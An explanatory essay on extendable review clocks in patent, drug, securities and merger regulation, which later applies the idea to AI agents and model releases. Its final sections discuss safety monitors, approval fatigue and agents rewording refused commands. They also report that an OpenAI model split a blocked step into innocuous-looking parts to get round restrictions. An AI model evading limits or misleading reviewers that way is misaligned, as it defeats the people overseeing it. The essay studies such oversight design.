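The main rival explanation is experience. According to Written Description (2014), a patent law blog, earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, and that this did not seem to be only because strict examiners leave. But examiners gain experience gradually, while a promotion cuts the time they are allotted per application on a particular date. A jump in grants at promotion therefore suggests that the reduced time is the cause, though promotion might also change an examiner's confidence or supervision at the same time.

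Examiners with less time grant more patents because the default is to grant. As Frakes and Wasserman point out, the law presumes that an application meets the requirements when the company files it, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse must grant the patent. A deadline has the same effect on a merger reviewer when the merger is allowed unless the reviewer objects in time.

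This finding is more about reviewer capacity than the waiting period, since doubling applicants' wait would not give examiners more time per case. Frakes and Wasserman propose giving examiners more hours, particularly senior examiners. They would also limit repeat applications, which add to the backlog, and replace the fees for issuing patents with higher fees for examining them, according to The Hamilton Project (2023).

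A critic quoted by IPWatchdog objects that more than 90 percent of patents never lead to a lawsuit, a licence or a product, so perfect examination would mostly be wasted. This is a reasonable objection to giving every application more time. One extra hour for each of the 1.4 million applications would take about 700 staff-years. The same hours could give 70,000 selected applications twenty more hours each, which would double the time a typical application gets. Selecting them is difficult because nobody knows at filing which patents will matter in court, whereas merger staff at least know how large the companies are and what they sell.

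### When small mergers no longer had to wait

Wollmann studied a change that removed the waiting period for many mergers by exempting them from reporting. Congress set the $50 million reporting minimum in 2000, and it took effect the next year. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the reasoning was that small mergers rarely threaten competition, so reviewing them costs more than it achieves.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares the newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notice. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the larger deals from the change among the smaller ones. For example, if mergers between competitors rose by 30 percent among small deals and by 10 percent among large ones, the estimated effect of the exemption would be 20 percentage points, because a general boom would presumably have raised both groups by 10 percent.

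Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies reacting to weaker scrutiny. The agencies could still sue over mergers of any size, but they rarely used that power against deals that companies no longer had to report.

The estimate relies on the assumption that the two groups would have moved together without the new law. The law changed as the technology boom ended, which might have reduced large deals more than small ones. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) addresses the related concern that the group of larger deals includes many mega-mergers, and adds further tests of the main results. A recession could explain a general shift towards small deals, but less easily a shift towards deals between competitors in particular.

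Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) raises a different objection in its title. More mergers between competitors need not mean higher prices, because a merger can lower costs and leave plenty of rivals. Wollmann's later *How to Get Away with Merger* partly answers this. It finds that exempt mergers between kidney dialysis providers almost completely avoided enforcement, increased concentration and made care worse, as measured by how often patients went to hospital or died. That is strong evidence of harm in one industry with very local markets, but the same harm can't be assumed for small mergers in general.

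Wollmann's results bear on deterrence, which the agencies' annual counts can't measure because they include only deals that companies chose to propose. The agencies extend only about two or three merger waits in a hundred, but the waiting period may also have a benefit if companies propose fewer harmful mergers because they expect an initial review. A short initial period might then be worthwhile even if it rarely led to an extension.

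The study can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the wait, because the exemption removed both. The FTC's four-page form of 1969 suggests that a notice alone doesn't give an agency much power, but nobody measured whether that form deterred anyone. The comparison also doesn't show whether a fixed thirty-day wait would deter companies as well as one that an agency can extend. The threat of a second request probably accounts for much of the deterrence, because a company that faced only an initial review could file, wait thirty days and close the deal.

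### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares a fixed window with an extendable one, and nobody else seems to have done so directly. The FDA's extension for major amendments would be a good first case to study. Simply comparing extended and unextended reviews would mislead, because a drug whose company sends a new trial report in month nine is probably a harder case than one whose company doesn't.

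The old timing rule offers a way to estimate the effect of an extension. Under a ten-month deadline, a trial report that arrived on the last day of month seven did not move the deadline, so staff had three months to read it. A report that arrived a day later could move the deadline to month thirteen, giving them almost six months. Drugs whose reports arrived just before or just after the cutoff should be alike on average, apart from the extra three months. If the drugs with more time had fewer warnings later, the extension would be the likely reason.

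Companies knew the rule and could have timed their amendments to avoid a delay or to get one, which would spoil the comparison. There would also be too few withdrawals to compare. About 3.5 percent of the drugs in the 2008 study left the market for safety reasons, so fifty amendments on each side of the cutoff would produce about two withdrawals in each group. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as label changes or reported side effects, which measure harm less directly.

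## Cases in which the clock mattered

Single cases show in detail how a review clock can fail, but not how often, because only the failures somebody noticed reach a court or a newspaper. The FTC and Justice Department brought three actions for civil penalties under the US merger notification law in fiscal 2025, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. There were about six serious violations that year if the agencies catch half of them, and 150 if they catch one in fifty.

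### Instagram, eight years after the FTC let it go

Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app, in 2012. By late May of that year the FTC had sent Facebook a second request, as iClarified reported in *Facebook Acquisition of Instagram to Undergo Lengthy FTC Investigation* (2012). The request extended the waiting period. On 22 August the commissioners voted 5-0 to close the investigation instead of letting the waiting period run out, and the FTC told the companies in its announcement that the deal "may now proceed as proposed".

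When the FTC allowed Facebook to acquire Instagram, its letters to the companies left open whether they had broken the law, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012).

The FTC also let Facebook buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, but sued over both purchases at the end of 2020. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, as Facebook is now called. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), he ruled on 18 November 2025, thirteen years after the first purchase.

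Waiting had made the FTC's case harder. An agency that sues before a merger closes has to show that the deal may substantially lessen competition. In 2020 the FTC sued under the Sherman Act, an older antitrust law, and had to prove that Meta held a monopoly. The statute that lets the FTC seek an injunction applies only to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Boasberg therefore required proof that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial. The FTC argued that a past violation should be enough if it was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that this might be a sensible rule but that Congress had not passed it.

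By 2025, TikTok, which reached the United States only in 2018, had become Meta's strongest rival. Americans spent just 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. Even in a market that included TikTok but not YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share of users' time at 54 percent, and American courts have rarely found a monopoly below about 70 percent. Boasberg noted that his 2021 and 2022 opinions in the case had not mentioned TikTok.

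The ruling doesn't settle whether the FTC was wrong in 2012, because Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had held a monopoly in earlier years. Another six months to read Facebook's files would probably not have helped the FTC, because the most useful evidence, how Instagram would have grown on its own, didn't exist yet. If the FTC had doubts in 2012, a promise from Facebook to run Instagram separately for a few years, followed by a second review, might have helped more than extra days before closing.

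The FTC appealed, arguing that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If the FTC wins that point, the date for assessing Meta's monopoly power would move back about five years, to a time when TikTok had been in the United States for only two years. In October 2026 the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*).

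### Share offerings while the SEC was shut

Much of the US government shut down for lack of funding from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and most of the SEC's staff stopped work. A company that wants to sell shares to the public normally gives up the automatic twenty-day clock and waits for the SEC to declare its registration statement effective. Companies that did this during the shutdown were waiting for officials who were not at work.

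Companies could instead leave out the paragraph that postpones the effective date, and some did. A statement filed this way on 8 October would take effect on 28 October without any action by the SEC. With the usual paragraph, the company would have had to wait until at least 13 November, and then for the staff to work through the backlog. A company that had already filed with the paragraph could amend the statement to remove it, and the twenty days would run from the amendment.

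The law's default kept the market open, but some investors may have bought shares in offerings the SEC had not fully reviewed. How much that mattered depends on when the company filed. If the staff had read and commented on a draft in September, the missing review in October mattered little. If the company first filed in October, nobody at the SEC had checked its accounts or its list of risks. The company and its banks were still liable for misleading statements, which gave them a reason to be careful. Companies chose whether to go ahead, and those most confident in their documents may have been the most likely to do so. Even a clean record for these offerings would therefore be weak evidence of what a staff review is worth.

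Most merging companies may also close their deal if the reviewer does not respond before the waiting period ends. If the merger agencies had nobody to read notices for thirty days, a harmful deal could close, and the agencies would have no liable bank to rely on. A legislature that lets companies proceed when the reviewer is silent could stop the clock while the reviewer's office is closed. Companies would then be delayed by a political dispute they did not cause. That may be acceptable for mergers, because they are hard to undo, but less so for share offerings, because prices move daily.

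### False certificates and altered filings

In November 2024 the Justice Department and four states sued to block UnitedHealth's $3.3 billion purchase of Amedisys, a rival provider of home health and hospice care. The Department also alleged that Amedisys had falsely certified that its responses to document requests were truthful and complete. The court approved a settlement in December 2025, according to the FTC and Justice Department. The companies agreed to sell at least 164 locations in 19 states, and Amedisys agreed to pay a $1.1 million penalty.

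The certification matters because substantial compliance starts the final thirty days of the wait. If an agency believes a false certification, it may spend those days reading an incomplete set of documents and let the deal close before it finds the gap. The Department was already suspicious enough of this deal to sue, so the missing documents probably did less harm than they would have in a closer case.

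The penalty was about 0.03 percent of the deal price. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 a day, it equals about 21 days of violation. It was one term in a larger settlement, so it doesn't show what a judge would have ordered.

The Justice Department's suit against KKR concerns the initial notices and alleges altered, withheld and missing filings. The Department calculates a maximum penalty of more than $650 million, which equals over 12,000 days of violation at the 2025 daily rate. The suit was still pending when the agencies published their annual report in 2026, and no court had found the allegations true.

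An altered initial notice is a particular problem for an extendable window, because the reviewer relies on the notice to decide whether to extend. Suppose a company's internal memo predicts that a merger will let it raise prices, and somebody deletes that sentence before filing. The deal looks harmless to the reviewer, so she lets the thirty days run out. A long fixed window would not help her spot the deletion, but it would give customers more time to notice the deal and complain.

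The agencies look for violations by following the news and trade publications, and they hear from competitors, customers and sometimes the companies themselves. These methods work much better for finding a missing notice than an altered one, because outsiders can see that two companies have merged but can't see their files. The agencies usually don't seek a penalty if a company forgot to file, corrects the mistake promptly, explains it acceptably and has no earlier violation. This gives honest companies a reason to come forward, but it doesn't help expose a company that deliberately edits a document.

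Random checks would help the agencies both detect altered documents and estimate how common they are. If the agencies asked 200 randomly chosen companies a year for the originals of their filed documents and found four altered sets, they could estimate that about 2 percent of notices were unreliable. The estimate would be rough, but no estimate can be made from the three penalty cases.

### Taking control before the wait ended

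Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy, another oil company, for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC's complaint of 7 January 2025, EP let Verdun and XCL Resources, which had the same management as Verdun, control significant parts of its daily operations before the deal closed. Lawyers call this gun jumping. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, and the court entered final judgment on 4 February 2026. Because the companies settled, no court tested the allegations at trial.

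El Paso bought Pacific Northwest's shares but left the company running separately for more than two years. According to the FTC, the buyers in the EP case ran part of the business before they owned it. Competition between two companies can end as soon as one controls the other's decisions, regardless of who owns the shares. Extending the wait does not prevent this and may make it more likely, because the buyer has more time to become impatient and the seller has more decisions to put off or hand over.

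The companies also have legitimate reasons to talk. A buyer that has promised $1.4 billion wants to stop the seller from selling its best assets in the meantime. Contracts therefore often require the buyer's consent to unusual transactions, but it is hard to decide when such a veto becomes day-to-day control. A waiting period needs rules on conduct as well as an end date, and a reviewer who sees only the notice and the contract will not learn what managers do.

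The $5.6 million penalty was 0.4 percent of the purchase price. At the 2025 maximum daily rate, it equals about 105 days of violation by one company, or 35 days by each of the three. A company that expects a long extension might consider a penalty of that size worth paying to start early, although it would also risk a suit over the merger itself.

Fear of delay can also lead a company to avoid the waiting period altogether. The FTC alleged that Edwards Lifesciences structured its 2024 purchase of a business from Genesis to avoid filing a notice, because it feared that a review would delay the deal while it negotiated to buy JenaValve, that business's only competitor. According to Mondaq, the $12 million settlement is the largest ever for failing to file. The FTC still sued to stop the JenaValve purchase and won a preliminary injunction in January 2026.

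### Paramount, Warner Bros. and a wait by agreement

On 12 June 2026 the Justice Department cleared Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without asking for concessions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paramount's $111-billion Warner Bros. acquisition clears key hurdle* (2026). Twelve states sued to block the deal on 13 July, and the Writers Guild of America, a union of screenwriters and news writers, sued the next day. The states had no waiting period of their own, so they needed a court order to stop the companies from merging.

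Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín temporarily halted the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. on 20 July. Four days later the companies accepted a longer wait, which she approved the same day. They could not close until five days after her ruling on the merits or 1 June 2027, whichever came first, as CBS News, which Paramount owns, reported in *Paramount to delay Warner Bros. merger until as late as June 2027*. They also promised not to take any steps to combine their operations, according to Engadget's *Paramount agrees to delay Warner Bros. merger into 2027*. In return, the states and the union withdrew their requests for a preliminary injunction, which made a hearing set for 3 August unnecessary.

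This agreement tied the end of the wait to an event but also set a latest date, which the statutory wait after a second request lacks. Wulfsohn (2026) reports in *Paramount-Warner Bros Discovery antitrust trial date set* that the judge set the trial for 2 March 2027. That left three months to hear the case and rule before the companies were free to close. The states could have asked for another order if the trial had overrun.

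Paramount had promised Warner Bros. shareholders about $650 million for each quarter that the deal stayed open after 30 September, or about $7 million a day (Brohi, 2026, *Paramount delays Warner Bros. Discovery merger amid antitrust lawsuits*). Waiting until 1 June would have cost it about $1.7 billion, or 1.5 percent of the purchase price. Paramount also owed a $7 billion fee if the deal collapsed. These payments would go from one group of investors to another, so they indicate the pressure on Paramount, but the cost of the delay to the public could be much smaller or larger.

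The states and Paramount settled on 21 September, nine days before the quarterly fee began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Consent Decree* (2026) requires the merged company to release at least 30 films in cinemas in each of the first two years and 32 in each of the next three. Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, had already promised in June to release 30 a year, so much of this term made a public promise enforceable. Paramount also agreed to invest $300 million a year in American film production and to negotiate separately for the two companies' basic cable channels for five years, according to CBS News' *Paramount Skydance reaches antitrust deal with states over Warner Bros. Discovery purchase*.

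The timing fits Garrod and Lyons's model, in which companies offer more when delay costs them more. But the states also had reasons to settle, because they would have had to persuade a judge to block a deal that the Justice Department had found harmless, and a loss in March would have left them with nothing. A single settlement isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The court approved the settlement on 30 September and the companies closed on 6 October, as Adelstein, Chang and Cummings (2026) report in *AGs' Paramount Settlement Reflects States' Growing Influence*. The agreed wait lasted 74 days of a possible 312. If the fee built up daily, the last few days cost Paramount roughly $40 million.

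A separate suit by consumers continues. The court dismissed it for a second time in October because the consumers had not properly alleged any harm (Perlman 2026, *Paramount Gets Viewers' Deal Challenge Tossed Again*). They filed again in November and asked the court to undo the merger or order the sale of businesses such as HBO Max and CNN (TheWrap, *Skydance Sued Again*). The promise not to combine operations expired when the deal closed. Ellison has said that the streaming services Paramount+ and HBO Max will run on the same technical systems within a year of closing. Separating them after that would be slower and more expensive.

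## Extendable delays for automated actions

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal set by a person. It may send emails, run commands, spend money or delete files, and other software can hold any of these steps for review before it takes effect. Suppose a firm tells its agent to clear out old invoices, and the agent decides to delete 40,000 records. The table shows how the waiting-period rules in American merger control would apply to that deletion.

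| Merger clock | Automated action | The invoice deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The system that runs the agent's commands reports each one before carrying it out | The reviewer sees the command, the records it would delete and the firm's instruction |
| Initial waiting period | A short hold on every action while an automated check looks for danger | Two seconds |
| Second request | A demand for an explanation or for records | Does tax law still require any of these invoices, and is there a backup? |
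| Substantial compliance | The reviewer has what she asked for | The backup log arrives after ten minutes |
| Extension | A longer hold on this action only | Up to 30 minutes after the log arrives, and four hours in total |
| Default on expiry | If the reviewer says nothing, the action runs or stays barred | The deletion stays barred |

A four-hour limit does little harm here, because nobody needs the invoices removed today. The same limit could do real harm if applied to a payment due at 5 p.m., so it has to depend on the action.

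The closest working version of an extendable delay is in Claude Code, a programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval. Reading files needs no check, and neither do edits inside the user's project, which the user can reverse from saved versions. Merger law similarly exempts deals below a minimum size, but the exemption here depends on how easily someone can undo the action. Most other actions go to a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons through the same information.

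The slower check is in effect a brief extension. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless ones, and the slower check cut this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the slower check raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

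Claude Code normally blocks a flagged action and lets the agent try another approach. A person steps in after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and if no one is available, the run ends.

### Speed, retries and unreliable explanations

Merging companies wait once, but an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and each step usually depends on the last. A fixed one-hour hold on every step would make a fifty-step task take more than two days. A two-second check on every step, with a one-hour extension for one step, would delay the task by an hour and 100 seconds. The initial period must therefore be so short that only software can do the first review.

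An agent can also reword a refused command and resubmit it within seconds, whereas a merging buyer can withdraw and refile without a new fee only once. Suppose reviewers receive 100 new cases an hour and refuse a fifth of all cases, including resubmissions, and half of the refused actions come back in another form. The load would settle at about 111 cases an hour. A system could limit this by treating similar attempts as one case, without restarting the clock. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related change that would let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

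The agent's account of its actions may also be unreliable. A company that lies to the agencies risks a fine, and an official has to certify its answers, but an agent has no money to lose and can write a persuasive reason for almost anything. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's own messages from what its checks read, leaving the user's messages and the agent's commands. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the checks less accurate on the test cases. Without them, however, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

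A second request to an agent should therefore ask for records that the reviewer can get from another system, such as the backup log. A written explanation is a weaker safeguard and too easy to supply. Merging companies take months to answer a second request, but an agent can answer in seconds, so nearly all the burden of an extension falls on the reviewer.

### A fleet of agents with too few reviewers

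Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour, and an automated check flags 1 percent of them, or 100 cases. If each case takes a reviewer three minutes, she can examine 20 an hour, and the company needs five reviewers. Six would be safer, because a queue with no spare capacity grows in the long run. If reviewers extend the delay on five of the hundred cases to investigate each for half an hour, that adds two and a half hours of work every hour, and the company needs at least eight people.

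Four reviewers examine 80 cases an hour, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour. The default determines what happens to the cases still waiting.

If actions go ahead when no reviewer responds within a one-hour hold, the backlog reaches 80 cases after four hours. From then on, 20 flagged actions an hour go ahead unexamined, or about 400 of the 2,400 flagged on the first day. A four-hour hold would only delay this until hour 16. Reviewers might also approve many actions hastily just before the holds end, as drug reviewers seem to do before their deadlines.

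If an action can't proceed until a reviewer approves it, nothing gets through unexamined, but after a day 480 actions are waiting and a new one must wait six hours. After a week, a new one must wait 42 hours. By then the company would probably be approving actions in bulk or switching the check off, and it would lose the protection that the stricter default was meant to provide.

The company could also use both defaults. Suppose 30 of the 100 flagged actions each hour are irreversible. The four reviewers examine those first and 50 of the others, and the remaining 20 reversible actions go ahead when their hold ends. The company still has too few reviewers, but it can undo the actions that nobody examined.

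Another response is to raise the threshold for flagging. If the check flags only the most suspicious 0.7 percent of actions, 70 cases arrive each hour and four reviewers can keep up. Suppose ten of the 10,000 hourly actions are harmful, and the check flags eight of them at the old threshold and seven at the new one. The reviewers see all seven at the new threshold. They saw an average of 6.4 an hour at the old one, because a fifth of the flagged cases expired regardless of how dangerous they were. Raising the threshold is better here because the check ranks actions well. If its ranking within the flagged group were useless, dropping 30 of the 100 cases would leave reviewers with an average of only 5.6 harmful ones. The merger agencies may have done something similar in 2021, when filings surged and second requests hardly rose.

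The accuracy of the check matters more than any of these choices. Out of 10,000 harmless actions an hour, Anthropic's fast filter would mistakenly flag 850, and examining them all would take 43 reviewers. The slower check would reduce these to 40, which two reviewers could handle.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* how the threshold should change with the queue. In their model, a language model answers questions and can refer any of them to human experts. It should refer a question only if the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the loss from referring it, including the expert's time and the extra waiting.

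Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, an expert's time costs $10 per question, each hour of waiting costs $1, and the experts finish one question every two hours. With an empty queue, a referral costs about $12, so the system should refer any answer with more than a 12 percent chance of being wrong. With twenty questions already in the queue, a new one waits 42 hours, which raises the threshold to 52 percent. Counting the delay that the referral causes to later questions would raise it further. In a test on medical questions, a method that ignored the queue did as well as one that accounted for it when the experts kept up, but much worse when they fell behind.

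When the queue is full, the system can't refer anything and the language model's answer stands. If the question is whether to allow a risky action, that is permission by silence. The system also gets feedback on an answer only if it refers the question, just as merger agencies rarely learn about the deals they let through. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use pessimistic estimates for answers it has little evidence on, so it refers more of them at first. A company could gather similar evidence by sending reviewers a small random sample of unflagged actions.

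The model assumes that experts are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops this assumption and lets a person's performance vary with the work she has already done. It sets a minimum and a maximum for the workload the system sends her.

### What people do with approval requests

Most coding agents ask the user before taking a risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

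The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. A reviewer in the fleet example would reach her fiftieth case after two and a half hours. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check had missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. On these figures, asking a person about every command adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

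Anthropic was testing its own product to justify a new default. The testers were not risking their own code, and they were doing another job when the request appeared. A dedicated reviewer who had three minutes per case and regularly saw real problems would probably do much better, though nobody seems to have tested that. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

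Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

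Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. That group blocked 53.9 percent. Screening therefore removed almost half the requests, and the small loss of protection could be due to chance.

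A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The strictest people had chosen "never" and so received fewer requests, which explains part of the high approval rate but not the lower blocking rate. A person who always chooses "ask" postpones the decision without improving it, as does a reviewer who extends every case.

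Yan decided what counted as overreach, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Even among those who decided on every action, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. They averaged about eight seconds on each decision.

People may also approve things that they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These reports include only failures, so they don't measure how often approval works, but they suggest that the notice should describe an action's effects as well as the command.

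With an extendable window, the system would ask a person only when an action looks suspicious. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this risk-adaptive screening, and finds it is the only approach claimed to offer both few requests and high security. No product used it at the time of that survey, in May 2026. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents tend to offer a choice between constant requests and an automated reviewer that users can hardly control. Anthropic's auto mode is close to risk-adaptive screening, but it usually refuses a suspicious action instead of holding it for a person.

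### A company whose code outran its reviewers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a real shortage of human review. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study used records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the changes join the shared code.

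The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Taken together, these figures mean that for every 100 pull requests before the surge there were 310 after it, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so reviewers were not doing less. Each person could write only so many useful comments, and the extra work went to software and to approvals without comment. The company dealt with the backlog by changing what counted as enough review,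 which included approving some changes automatically.

The coarse measures of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out slower damage, since these measures miss security flaws, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may see smaller surges.

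Code review suits automation because developers can reverse most changes. A company whose agents make payments or send messages would need better evidence before it moved a third of its actions away from human reviewers.

### Reviewing a sequence of actions

If each action has its own waiting period, a reviewer can miss harm that only the whole sequence reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. When restrictions blocked it, the model kept trying, whereas earlier models would have given up and returned to the user. In one case it divided a blocked step into parts that each looked acceptable. The FTC accused Edwards Lifesciences of splitting up a reportable deal in a similar way.

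OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads everything the model has done in a session. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to get round a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who examines the record and can let the work continue. This is an extendable delay that blocks the work by default, because the session stays paused until the user acts. The extension covers the whole session, so rewording a command doesn't start a new waiting period.

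To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no rates, and the model doesn't always behave the same way in a replay. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing unnecessary pauses, but it doesn't say how many users resumed a paused session without reading the record. If users treated pauses the way Anthropic's testers treated requests, much of the benefit would be lost.

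Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single step. Some of the plan rejections are presumably about taste and not danger, but they show that people do read a request when it is rare and covers a whole piece of work. Experienced users also seem to prefer supervising at this level. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that they turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often.

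### Waiting periods for new AI models

Releasing an AI model resembles a merger more closely than anything an agent does. Developers release few models a year and prepare each for months, so a reviewer could examine every one. Some releases are also hard to undo, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one whose files the public has downloaded.

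*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposed that developers report powerful models to a national registry before public release. This would require notice but no waiting period, much like the FTC's four-page merger form of 1969, and would probably have the same weakness if a developer had nothing to lose by releasing the model before the registry's staff had read the report.

The newsletter The Default State refers to a thirty-day period in a US executive order and raises the question of whether it will become the default or whether some classes of risk will get shorter or longer periods. Periods set by class would still be fixed, so a model in a low-risk class with an alarming test result would go ahead on schedule unless the reviewer could extend that model's period.

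Congress has concentrated on the power to stop a model. The U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, provides for licensed independent verification organisations and defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want the government to have a similar power and AI companies to have a duty of care, in a draft that would override state AI laws. News reports on these drafts mention no waiting period for every new model.

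Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, the only agency that could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

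This resembles American merger law before 1976, when the government could sue to stop a merger but the deal could go ahead in the meantime. If an evaluator finished on the day of release, the public could use the model for three days before the Department heard of the danger, and for longer while the judge considered the request. A short automatic hold that began with the report, and that the judge could extend, would close that gap without delaying any model that evaluators had not reported.

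The News International notes two other objections to the draft, that its thresholds are high and that its author is a company it would regulate. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation, and Democrats have resisted such overrides in earlier proposals. In its favour, a high threshold and the need for a judge's approval make it hard for officials to use delay to win unrelated concessions.

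The American government can already stop a model by other means. Export controls ended access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. With a review clock, a developer would at least know in advance who can extend a hold and when it must end.

A harder objection is that reviewers may not know what to do with the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal from OpenAI for specifying its override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. Without agreed tests, a reviewer cannot say what result would end an extension, and a thirty-day wait would mostly just delay the action.

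OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows the limits of testing before release. Its existing evaluations missed the behaviour that appeared in limited internal use, so a longer wait with the same tests would probably not have found it. A small monitored release, which a reviewer could extend before allowing a wider one, would produce better evidence. The waiting period would also have to start before public release, because the model was already acting on OpenAI's own systems when the behaviour appeared.
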